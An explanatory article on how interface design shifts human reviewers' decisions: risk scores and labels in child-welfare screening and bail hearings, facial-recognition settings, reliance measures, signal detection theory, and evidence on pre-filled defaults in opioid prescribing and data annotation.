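# How interface defaults and displayed recommendations shift human reviewers' decisions

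## The review screen and how its influence is measured

Many organisations let software propose a decision, then require a person, the reviewer, to approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Reviewers include child-welfare workers, police officers, judges and people who label data. Someone else, such as a vendor, agency, manager or legislature, arranges the screen on which the reviewer judges each case, and that arrangement can change her decision even when the case and the software stay the same. The way a form, shop or screen presents options is called choice architecture, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined in their 2008 book *Nudge*.

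### A screen and its settings

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate a report of suspected neglect or abuse ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). In August 2016 the county gave them a risk-assessment tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the information they then had when making this decision.

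The case file combines what the caller said with the county's records on the children and adults involved, which contain hundreds of data elements. The tool also displays a score from 1 to 20, based on two statistical models. One estimates the probability that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call about the same child again. The tool sorts each probability into one of twenty bands and displays the highest band that any child on the referral reaches on either model. This kind of score is a prediction, meaning an estimate that something is true or will happen, and does not recommend what to do about it.

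Some referrals also carry the label "mandatory screen-in", which is a recommendation, a displayed statement of which action to take. The label appears when at least one child's score for removal from the home reaches the cut-off of 18. A cut-off is the score at which the displayed category or recommendation changes. Workers can override the label, meaning that their decision departs from the displayed output, but in Allegheny they need a supervisor's approval. Despite the word "mandatory", workers often overrode it and screened in only 66% of the referrals that carried the label.

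Nearly all of this could have been different with the same two models. The tool could display the average across the children instead of the maximum, or show the two predictions separately. A cut-off of 17 would put the label on more families. The label could read "high risk", which would state a prediction instead of a recommendation. The county could also have required a supervisor's approval for screening in cases with the lowest scores, or not required approval for any decision.

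Other review screens have a field that is already filled in. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had people check greenhouse-gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a figure attributed to an AI system, with the question "Is this correct?" The reviewer chose "Correct" or "Incorrect", and one version of the screen then asked for the right figure. The proposed figure is already on the screen, but the reviewer must still press a button. If the software stored the figure whenever she moved on without answering, the figure would be a default, the option or value that stands if the reviewer does nothing. The difference looks small on the screen, but people tend to leave defaults in place.

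When there are many possible answers, the screen usually lists a few of them. British police can compare a face from CCTV with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The system lists the most similar images and, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, a trained operator decides whether any of them is a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the software behind these searches, describes two settings, which are the number of images to return and the minimum similarity an image needs to appear. With no minimum, the right person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches (99.9%) for people in the test database. With a minimum of 0.9, the right person came top in 91.9% of these searches, and no search for a person outside the database produced a false candidate.

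Operators seldom choose between those settings themselves. Police chiefs raised the minimum in 2024, after an evaluation showed that wrong candidates came up more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. Citing police documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches with any potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and that the chiefs reversed the change a month later when forces complained of losing leads. The higher minimum would have left operators with far fewer faces to compare, even if they compared them exactly as before.

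Designers also choose how the accept and reject buttons work. The Home Office told the ICO, the British information regulator, that staff may accept or reject recommendations from IPIC, a tool that proposes immigration actions, and that the department sets no targets for either. Privacy International, a campaign group that has examined documents about the tool, reports that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

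### Agreement and influence

How often reviewers agree with a screen is a poor measure of its influence, as a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. A judge there decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash bail. A risk tool computes three scores from the person's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula combines them with local policy to recommend one or the other. In the trial, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge received the tool's output in a random subset of cases and not in the rest.

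When the judge saw the formula's output, the decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases. The formula also generated recommendations for cases in which the judge saw no output, and the decisions matched those in 69.9%. The judge could not have followed recommendations that were never shown, so most of the agreement came from the judge and the formula independently reaching the same answer. The influence of the output is the difference between the two figures, 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

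The trial counts also show that the judge's decisions moved toward the formula's recommendations. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the output and 52% with it. When the formula recommended release on a signature, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the output and 11% with it. These shifts offset each other, so the overall cash bail rate was about a quarter either way and did not reveal the tool's effect.

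The trial had comparable cases judged under different screens. Ideally the cases would be identical, which a laboratory can arrange by showing the same cases to different groups of people. A court cannot hear an arrest twice as if for the first time, so Ben-Michael and colleagues relied on random assignment, which makes the two sets of cases alike on average. Such a comparison measures only the combined effect of whatever differed between the screens. In Dane County the judge received the scores and recommendation together, so the 5.6 points reflect both.

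An effect of that size is not unusual for courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Laboratory data suggest something similar. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged cases both with and without AI advice, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to detecting fake videos. Its estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. People therefore moved towards the AI's answer by nearly the same amount in both cases, and their overall accuracy rose only because the AI was right 77% of the time.

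Many experiments instead ask the reviewer for her own judgement first, then show her the system's output and let her revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design. With it, researchers can compute a switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. The design also avoids a problem with using agreement as a measure. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), researchers who lack the person's judgement before and after the advice have no baseline for distinguishing reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway. For the same reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own prior prediction in its assumptions.

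*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when a reviewer's first judgement already matches the advice. Only cases where the two differ are informative, and for a yes-or-no question these cases form four patterns.

| First judgement | System's output | Final decision | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance |
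| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |

In Berger and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with advice mostly kept their first answer. They adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was incorrect.

That stubbornness raises a doubt about the method, because asking for a first judgement changes the screen. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it, whereas the Allegheny call worker has the score available while still deciding. Switch fractions may therefore understate the influence of screens that show the output from the start, as many working systems do. Comparing groups avoids this problem but yields only averages, so it cannot identify the cases in which the output swayed a particular reviewer.

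Outside the laboratory, researchers can often only compare decisions made before and after a tool is introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the Allegheny tool should have displayed for each referral, including those from before its introduction. Among referrals that qualified for the "mandatory screen-in" label, workers had screened in 58% before the tool existed and 71% afterwards. As in Dane County, the change did not show in the overall rate, which stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. The researchers found no other change in policy or in the type of calls at the time, and they attribute the rise to the tool. They cannot separate the effects of the number, the label and the supervisor's approval, because all three were introduced in the same month.

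A software fault made a second comparison possible. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen was sometimes too low or too high, and two referrals with the same correct score could show different ones. Among referrals that should have carried the label, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even where the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the display made no difference to these cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 13-point rise. Workers may have learned from months of using the tool what a high-risk file looks like. Or the correct records, which they could still open, may have made the danger plain in just those files that the fault affected. Nobody randomised either comparison, and the evidence does not resolve the discrepancy.

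De-Arteaga and colleagues were looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. It can cause omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite contradictory information. Influence alone is not evidence of automation bias. A worker who sees a high score, goes back to the records and finds an old injury report has responded as the county hoped. To distinguish her from a colleague who simply obeys the score, researchers have to compare how each does when the score is wrong.

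### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Beck and colleagues count the two ways of mishandling an output separately. Undercorrection is the acceptance of a wrong output, and overcorrection is the changing of a correct one. As rates:

undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

overcorrection = correct outputs changed ÷ all correct outputs

In their experiment, four of the seven screens that counted towards the results showed wrong figures and three showed correct ones. A participant who let one wrong figure through and rejected one correct figure had an undercorrection rate of 25% and an overcorrection rate of 33%.

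Each rate has its own denominator because, when a system is mostly right, accuracy alone can rank a reviewer who reads nothing above one who reads carefully. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it has 95% accuracy and a 100% undercorrection rate. A second reviewer who reads carefully, corrects 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly changes 57 correct outputs has 93.3% accuracy, a 20% undercorrection rate and a 6% overcorrection rate.

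Calculating these rates requires knowing the right answer, which Beck and colleagues took from expert labels. In a bail court the right answer is only partly known, because when a judge requires cash bail, no one can observe how the person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that random assignment still makes it possible to estimate the difference in misclassification between the judge alone and the judge with the tool, but not either rate by itself. In Dane County, the tool's output changed judges' decisions, but they found no significant difference in misclassification.

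### Sensitivity and criterion

A review screen can change error rates in two unrelated ways. It may help reviewers tell true cases from false ones, or it may just make them more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures these two effects separately.

Suppose a reviewer looks at pairs of photographs that a system has proposed as matches and confirms or rejects each pair. Her hit rate, H, is the share of true matches she confirms, and her false alarm rate, F, is the share of false matches she confirms. The theory assumes that each pair gives her some amount of evidence that the two faces belong to the same person. This amount follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution for both true and false matches, with the same spread but a higher average for true matches. She confirms a pair whenever the evidence exceeds a certain threshold.

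Two numbers then describe her:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages. It measures how well she tells true from false, regardless of how readily she says yes. The criterion, c, is the point at which she starts to say yes, measured from the midpoint between the averages. At c = 0 she favors neither answer. A negative c means she needs less evidence to say yes (a "liberal" criterion), and a positive c means she needs more (a "conservative" one). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applies these formulas to screens with and without AI recommendations.

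Now give her 500 true matches and 500 false ones. She confirms 400 of the true and 100 of the false, so H = 0.80 and F = 0.20. Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84, which makes d' = 1.68 and c = 0. Next, let a new screen lower her criterion to −0.5 and leave her sensitivity alone. To find the new rates one runs the formulas backwards, with Φ for the normal distribution function itself:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) = Φ(0.84 + 0.5) = Φ(1.34) = 0.91

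F = Φ(−d'/2 − c) = Φ(−0.84 + 0.5) = Φ(−0.34) = 0.37

| | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True matches missed, of 500 | 100 | about 45 |
| False matches confirmed, of 500 | 100 | about 183 |
| All errors, of 1,000 | 200 | about 228 |

Her accuracy falls from 80% to about 77%, a change that a small experiment could easily fail to detect, but the number of people she wrongly identifies rises by more than 80%. Because the system proposed every pair as a match, confirming a false match counts as an undercorrection and rejecting a true match counts as an overcorrection. Undercorrection rises from 20% to 37%, while overcorrection falls from 20% to 9%.

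If a better screen raised H to 0.91 while F stayed at 0.20, d' would rise from 1.68 to 2.18, a real gain in reviewers' ability to tell the pairs apart.

Whether a lower criterion does harm depends on the mix of true and false matches in the queue. The same shift to −0.5 cuts errors from 200 to about 118 when the queue holds 900 true matches and 100 false ones, but raises them from 200 to about 339 when those proportions are reversed. The relative seriousness of the two errors also matters, and no formula can determine it, because missing a lead and making an innocent person a suspect are hard to measure on one scale.

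Berger and colleagues apply the same mathematics to how people use advice. Their model measures how well a reviewer tells correct advice from incorrect advice, instead of true matches from false ones, and how ready she is to rely on advice in general. They find that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and, on the whole, too reluctant to take it.

A single value of c can also mislead when the system recommends yes in some cases and no in others. A reviewer who follows the system will need less evidence for a yes when it recommends yes, and more when it recommends no. The two shifts may cancel when averaged over all cases, much as the two movements in cash bail did in Dane County, and her criterion will appear unchanged. The remedy is to compute H, F and c separately for each recommendation and compare them with the values for the same cases shown without a recommendation.

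## Pre-filled decisions

A pre-filled decision is a decision field that already contains a default value when the reviewer sees it. Electronic prescribing is a well-studied example. When a doctor types the name of a painkiller, the software enters "12" as the number of tablets. She can sign the prescription as it stands or change the number without asking permission or giving a reason.

Much of the early evidence that starting values matter came from outside the professions. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts two classic results. In a study of organ donation, 82% of people chose to donate when donating was the default, and 42% did when not donating was the default. Among new employees, 86% joined a retirement plan when it was preselected, and 50% did when it was not. A default has little effect when it matches what people already want. In the donation study, 79% of people given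 no default chose to donate, so the "yes" default raised the rate by only three percentage points, while the "no" default lowered it by 37.

### Endorsement, ease and endowment

Psychologists explain the effect of defaults through three channels. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tested these against the published experiments. One channel is implied endorsement. The doctor may assume that somebody knowledgeable chose the 12 and take it as the hospital's advice.

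Another reason is that keeping the default takes less work than changing it. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) counted 9 keystrokes and clicks to accept the pre-filled quantity on one prescribing screen and 24 to write a larger prescription.

The remaining channel is endowment, people's reluctance to give up something they feel they already have. A preselected option can feel like theirs, though this is easier to imagine with their own pension plan than with someone else's medication. On a review screen, the nearest equivalent is probably the status quo, because the decision looks as if it has already been made and the reviewer would be the one undoing it.

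If all three channels work, defaults that use more of them should have larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues report partial support for this in *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, published in Behavioral Scientist. Studies designed to trigger endorsement or endowment tended to find larger effects, but they did not find that ease explained why some defaults work better than others.

This does not rule out ease as a reason defaults work. Nearly every default saves some effort, so the studies may differ too little in ease for a comparison between them to detect its effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* classifies defaults as interventions on effort and estimates their average effect at 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 1.00 from 14 results. But this classification is a choice and does not show that defaults work because they save effort.

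How to redesign a screen depends on why reviewers keep the pre-filled value. Some take it for advice, and they might stop keeping it if they learned that it came with the software and nobody had thought about it. Others keep it because they have many more cases to finish, and they would need a quicker way to change it.

### How much of the effect survives

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. According to Columbia Business School, this result means that when people choose between two options, they choose the preselected one 27 percent more often than the other.

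To convert d into percentage points, suppose people's inclinations towards an option follow a bell curve, and each person picks the option when her inclination passes a certain threshold. A d of 0.68 centred on an even split raises the share choosing the option from 37% to 63%, or about 27 percentage points. The same d changes fewer people's choices when the split is less even. For example, it raises the share choosing an option from 5% to only about 17%.

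The effects varied widely across the 58 studies. Most found that people moved towards the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from it. Defaults worked better on consumer choices than on environmental ones such as green energy. The average effect of 0.68 therefore doesn't show what a particular default on a particular form would do.

The average may also be too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and a small experiment usually has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, so pooling published results exaggerates the true effect. The debate over this publication bias is about nudges, a broader class of interventions that includes defaults, reminders and simpler wording. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) estimates the average effect of all nudges at d = 0.43.

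Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combining two kinds of correction. One estimates how much likelier some results are to be published than others. The other checks whether imprecise studies report bigger effects than precise ones, as they would if imprecise studies were published only when they happened to find big effects. The method averages many models of these kinds, giving more weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect for all nudges fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

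Defaults belong to a subgroup that Mertens and colleagues call "structure", which also covers changes to the effort, range and consequences of options. The evidence for an effect was stronger in this subgroup than in the other two. Its average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study. With the 0.12 estimate, the data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well, and with the 0.23 estimate they favoured an effect by about three to one. Both intervals run from zero to above 0.4. The title's "No evidence" is fair for nudges as a whole but too strong for this subgroup.

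| Estimate | d | Shift around an even split, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 27 |
| "Structure" nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 | 23 |
| "Structure" nudges, corrected, most precise results | 0.23 | 9 |
| "Structure" nudges, corrected, all results | 0.12 | 5 |
| All nudges, corrected | 0.04 | 2 |

In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception, but they based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence that 0.68 is right.

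The economists DellaVigna and Linos avoided publication bias in another way, by obtaining the complete trial records of two "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the nudges in these 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples in the academic trials. The nudge units' effects were small but real, and the figures again cover nudges of all kinds.

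Some critics reject the averages altogether. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages include invalid tests and combine results that cannot be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) similarly argues that a single average, corrected or not, is at best the centre of a wide distribution and cannot give the effect of any specific intervention.

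That objection seems right, and it applies equally to a corrected average near zero and to 0.68. None of these corrections isolates defaults. If a designer needs a number in advance, the corrected "structure" estimates suggest a shift of roughly 5 to 10 points around an even split, but the true figure could well be higher or lower. Observing professionals doing their ordinary work is a better guide.

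### Tablets in a box

Hospitals in the United States have changed the default quantities for opioid prescriptions many times, hoping to leave fewer spare tablets in people's homes. Most of these changes had no control group. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, ran a randomised trial at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency department sites in the Bronx. They paired similar sites and randomly assigned one site in each pair a default of 10 tablets for new prescriptions. The other sites kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank box. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, counting one prescription per patient.

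At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the control sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%, although their default had not changed. After adjusting for that rise and for differences among patients, prescribers and sites, Bachhuber and colleagues attribute an increase of 7.6 percentage points to the default (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). On the scale used above, this is a d of about 0.2, close to the corrected "structure" estimates. A study of the intervention sites alone would have reported an increase of nearly 16 points, about twice the adjusted estimate.

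The default lowered the average prescription by 2.1 tablets, and the effect had not faded a year and a half later. In the 30 days after a prescription, counting reorders, patients received 2.7 fewer tablets, but the difference in total dose was not statistically significant, so it is less clear whether they received less opioid overall.

The new default may have been too low for patients on the most tightly controlled drugs in the trial. Its effect on the share who needed a reorder was 4.8 percentage points higher for them than for patients taking weaker opioids, and its effect on the share who went to an emergency department was 1.7 points higher. They also received more total opioid over the month. These comparisons were exploratory, so they deserve caution, but they are what we would expect if some prescribers accepted 10 tablets for patients who needed more.

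Ancker and colleagues compared two organisations in New York that introduced the same default of 12 tablets, a three-day supply. At an academic practice, the share of prescriptions that short rose from about 12% to 31%. After accounting for the existing trend, they estimated an immediate jump of 11 percentage points. At a network of community clinics, where 44% of prescriptions were already that short, the jump was 7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

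The default may have had an effect at the clinics too, since the confidence interval runs from −2 to about 17 points, which includes the academic practice's result. Ancker and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect because practice at the clinics already matched the default, but more than half of the clinics' prescriptions were still longer than three days. The difference between the sites could reflect a ceiling or their different starting screens. The clinics' boxes had been blank, while many at the academic practice had been pre-filled with 7 or 30 days' supply, so the same new default was a bigger change there.

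The clinics saved a good deal of typing. Their prescribers used 3,552 keystrokes and clicks to write 148 short prescriptions in the six months before the change, and 1,323 to write 147 in the six months after it. A default can be worth having for that saving even where it changes no decisions.

### Tablets prescribed per tablet of default

Because these defaults are numbers, dividing the change in the average prescription by the change in the default gives a slope that measures their influence. The slope would be 0 if prescribers ignored the default and 1 if they always followed it.

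Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, give the figures for a San Francisco hospital that lowered its default from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription fell from 14.01 tablets to 12.00, so

slope = (14.01 − 12.00) ÷ (20 − 12) = 0.25

or a quarter of a tablet for each tablet of default. The slope was about 0.15 for physicians, 0.29 for nurse practitioners and 0.36 for physician assistants. The study compared one hospital before and after the change, much of it during the pandemic, so the slope may include other influences.

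A slope of 0.25 could mean that every prescriber moves a quarter of the way towards the default. It could also mean that prescribers leave the box alone in a quarter of cases and otherwise write what they would have written anyway. In both cases, with k for the slope, D for the default and A for the average that prescribers would write with no default,

average prescription = k × D + (1 − k) × A

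With k = 0.25, the San Francisco figures imply that A is 12. The old default of 20 gives 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 12 = 14 tablets, and the new default of 12 gives 12. On this reading, the new default matched the average that the department's clinicians would have written without a default. A default of 30 would have produced an average of 16.5 tablets, and a default of 8 an average of 11. For a hospital that writes 10,000 such prescriptions a year, that is a difference of 55,000 tablets.

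*By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) reports the whole distribution of prescriptions, which is needed to tell whether people copy a pre-filled number or choose numbers closer to it. A Wisconsin emergency department stopped pre-filling prescriptions with 20 tablets and left the box blank, without telling anyone. Prescriptions for exactly 20 fell from 50% to 23% of the total, while those for fewer than 20 rose from 43% to 68% and those for more than 20 rose from 7% to 9%. If doctors who kept the default would otherwise have written 20 as often as everyone else, they had copied the pre-filled number in about 35% of the earlier prescriptions.

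Most of those prescribers would have given fewer tablets, and a few would have given more. Santistevan and colleagues think the wider spread may reflect better care, since a sprain and a fracture call for different amounts. They did not check this against patients' pain or diagnoses.

*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports the same change at a trauma centre in Memphis, using records from 2017 and 2018. When the hospital removed a default of 20 tablets, the average prescription for the most common opioid fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. With A = 15.35, the formula gives k = 0.60, so prescribers there seem to have relied on the default far more than those in San Francisco.

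The response in Memphis depended on who was prescribing. Senior surgeons and emergency staff, including physicians and residents, cut their prescriptions by about 5 or 6 tablets. Surgical residents and the surgical department's nurse practitioners and physician assistants barely changed theirs. Lord and colleagues think it more likely that the old default had shaped these prescribers' habits than that 20 tablets suited their patients, because the senior surgeons would have been treating similar patients and did cut back. If so, a default can keep influencing decisions after designers remove it, and comparing it with a blank box will understate its effect.

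| Setting | Change of default | Approximate k | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx, 36 sites | 30 or blank to 10 | 0.1 | Randomised |
| San Francisco | 20 to 12 | 0.25 | Before and after |
| Wisconsin | 20 to blank | 0.35 | Before and after |
| Memphis | 20 to blank | 0.60 | Before and after |

The Bronx figure is rough because it divides 2.1 tablets by a cut of 20, and some of the old boxes were blank. Still, the only randomised study in the table gives the smallest value. Opioid prescribing was falling across the country in these years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the default's effect from that of other changes.

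The slope may not be constant either. Bachhuber and colleagues cite a randomised study in emergency departments by Montoy and colleagues (2020), in which a default of 10 tablets led to a higher average quantity than a default of 12. One possible reason is that a doctor who finds 10 too few has to type a number and may pick a round one such as 20, whereas she would have accepted 12. The formula works for small changes around a default that people find acceptable, but it can't be relied on far outside that range.

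### How long the effect lasts

Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024), in *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, followed seven hospitals for almost five years after the hospitals lowered their default prescription from 30 tablets to 12. The average prescription after surgery fell from the equivalent of 32 standard oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021. Coppersmith and colleagues conclude that the benefits kept accumulating.

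The data do not establish that. They begin in May 2017, the month of the change, so there is no earlier baseline, and there was no control group. Over the same period, the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20%.

The shape of the decline also fits badly with prescribers copying a default, which should produce one sudden drop and a cluster of prescriptions at exactly 12 tablets. Over the five years, the share of prescriptions equal to the default in strength rose from 14% to 24%, but the share below it rose more, from 18% to 35%. Copying doesn't directly explain why a surgeon would delete 12 and type 8. She may have taken the lower default as a sign that the hospital wanted smaller prescriptions, or she may have been influenced by the same news that other surgeons in the state were reading. The study does show that prescribers did not return to 30, and that the share of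 patients needing a refill stayed between 18% and 20%.

Defaults seem to change prescribing whether or not prescribers are told about them. The San Francisco hospital announced its change in emails and staff meetings, while the Wisconsin department did not announce its change. *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* tested an unannounced lower default for young people having their tonsils out and found more prescriptions at the new number than in a control group. Prescribers changed what they wrote in all three places. If implied endorsement is at work, the pre-filled number apparently conveys it without an announcement.

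### Decisions with strong and weak preferences

Some hospital defaults have had far larger effects than those on opioids. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed hospital studies that included nine changes to defaults, each with a reported improvement. To get doctors to order a platelet count after a platelet transfusion, one hospital changed the order from optional to preselected. The share of patients with an order rose from 7% to 59.4%. When the researchers reversed the default, the share fell to 7.5%, so a general trend or a staff memo is unlikely to explain the rise.

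A busy doctor may have no firm view on whether to order a routine test such as a platelet count, but she is likely to have one on how many opioid tablets to give a patient. Jachimowicz's team came to a similar conclusion from their meta-analysis, that the intensity and distribution of people's own preferences affect how well a default works. A pre-filled answer on a review screen would therefore probably have the most influence when the reviewer is unsure or does not much care. Those cases include the difficult ones, which are presumably why the organisation wanted a human reviewer.

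A change counted as an improvement in such a review can also leave the average decision unchanged. One of the nine changes introduced a default of 10 opioid tablets at two emergency departments that previously had no default. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 21% to 43%, but the average number of tablets did not change. Presumably some doctors who would have prescribed 20 tablets prescribed 10 instead, as did some who would have prescribed 6. A default draws decisions toward it from above and below, so its effect will not show in the average if it is near the middle of what people already do.

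Raban and colleagues judged none of the studies behind these nine changes to be at low risk of bias. Randomised trials give less favourable results, though for a wider class of interventions. In *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 54 such trials in primary care, covering alerts and reminders as well as defaults. The nudges improved 30 of 38 measures of routine activity, such as documentation, but only 4 of 12 measures of patient safety and 1 of 7 clinical outcomes. Of the 11 trials of nudges meant to make clinicians do less of something, as the opioid defaults are, only one reported a better outcome.

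### When software fills in each case

In all these hospitals, a person chose one value and the screen showed it as the default for every patient. An AI system can compute a different value for each case. It might suggest a label to an annotator, who marks text or images to train other software, or draft a doctor's reply to a patient's message. The greenhouse-gas figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues were proposals of this kind.

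The hospital slopes do not apply directly to labels computed from the item itself. Raban and colleagues excluded studies of machine learning from their review, and a default of 12 tablets contains no information about the individual patient, whereas a computed label usually contains information about its item. A reviewer who relies on such a label may therefore be behaving sensibly, and a high k is no longer a sign of carelessness. The important question is whether k falls when the label is wrong. If a reviewer keeps 95% of labels whether they are correct or wrong, the field has replaced her judgement, but if she keeps 95% of the correct ones and only 20% of the wrong ones, its main effect is to reduce her typing.

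Drafted text, unlike a single number, can leave out something important. If a draft reply to a patient contains a wrong dose, the doctor can see it and compare it with the patient's record. If the draft omits a warning to come in today, the message still looks complete. She will catch the omission only if she has already done the work the draft was meant to save her, which is deciding what the reply should contain.

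### Why accepted errors pile up

People who fill in a blank field also make mistakes, sometimes more than people given a pre-filled one, but their mistakes tend to differ. One doctor prescribes too many tablets and another too few, so over many prescriptions the errors partly cancel. Errors that people accept from the same pre-filled field are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

In San Francisco, prescriptions before the change varied with a standard deviation of 6.75 tablets. Suppose all of this variation was independent error, with none of it due to what patients needed. The total over n prescriptions would then typically be off by 6.75 × √n tablets, or about 213 tablets over 1,000 prescriptions. The higher default added about 2 tablets to each prescription, or about 2,000 in all. Over 10,000 prescriptions, the random error would grow to 675 tablets and the default's effect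 to about 20,000. The average random error per prescription therefore shrinks as prescriptions accumulate, while the default's effect stays at about 2 tablets each.

Labelling projects often guard against individual mistakes by having several people label each item and taking the majority answer. This works well for independent errors. Suppose three annotators answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 items, each wrong 10% of the time and independently of the others. At least two of them have to be wrong about the same item for the majority to be wrong, which happens with probability

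3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or in 28 items.

Now suppose software pre-fills the answers, getting 950 right and 50 wrong. Each annotator accepts 60% of the wrong answers (undercorrection) and changes 2% of the right ones (overcorrection). The annotators still work separately, but they all start from the same 50 mistakes.

| Per 1,000 items | Blank field | Pre-filled field |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each annotator | 100 | 49 |
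| Items with a wrong majority answer | 28 | about 34 |
| Items on which all three agree on the wrong answer | 1 | about 11 |

The panel's answers have become worse even though every annotator has become twice as accurate. This result depends on how many wrong pre-filled answers the annotators leave uncorrected. At an undercorrection rate of 40%, the panel would get about 19 items wrong, fewer than with blank fields. The break-even rate in this example is about 53%.

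Even where the panel becomes more accurate, its remaining errors are of a different kind. Almost all of them are among the 50 items that the software got wrong, and software errors are seldom random. If the software mistakes sarcastic complaints for praise, the errors left after review will be sarcastic complaints labelled as praise, and a system trained on those labels will learn the same mistake. The Bronx trial may have had a similar problem, since the patients for whom a default of 10 tablets seems to have been too low were mostly those on the stronger drugs.

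Project managers tend to treat agreement between annotators as a sign that a label is right, but this check is poor at finding such errors. In the example, all three annotators agree on a wrong answer about eleven times as often as before. To find these cases, an organisation needs some answers that the software did not influence. It can leave the field blank for a random sample of items and compare the labels made with and without the default. The platelet researchers likewise learned the effect of their default by switching it off.

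## What it costs the reviewer to disagree

A reviewer who spots a mistake still has to act on it, and the interface designer decides how much work that takes. Changing a pre-filled prescription takes a few extra keystrokes, but other overrides require a corrected value, a written reason or, as in Allegheny County, a supervisor's approval.

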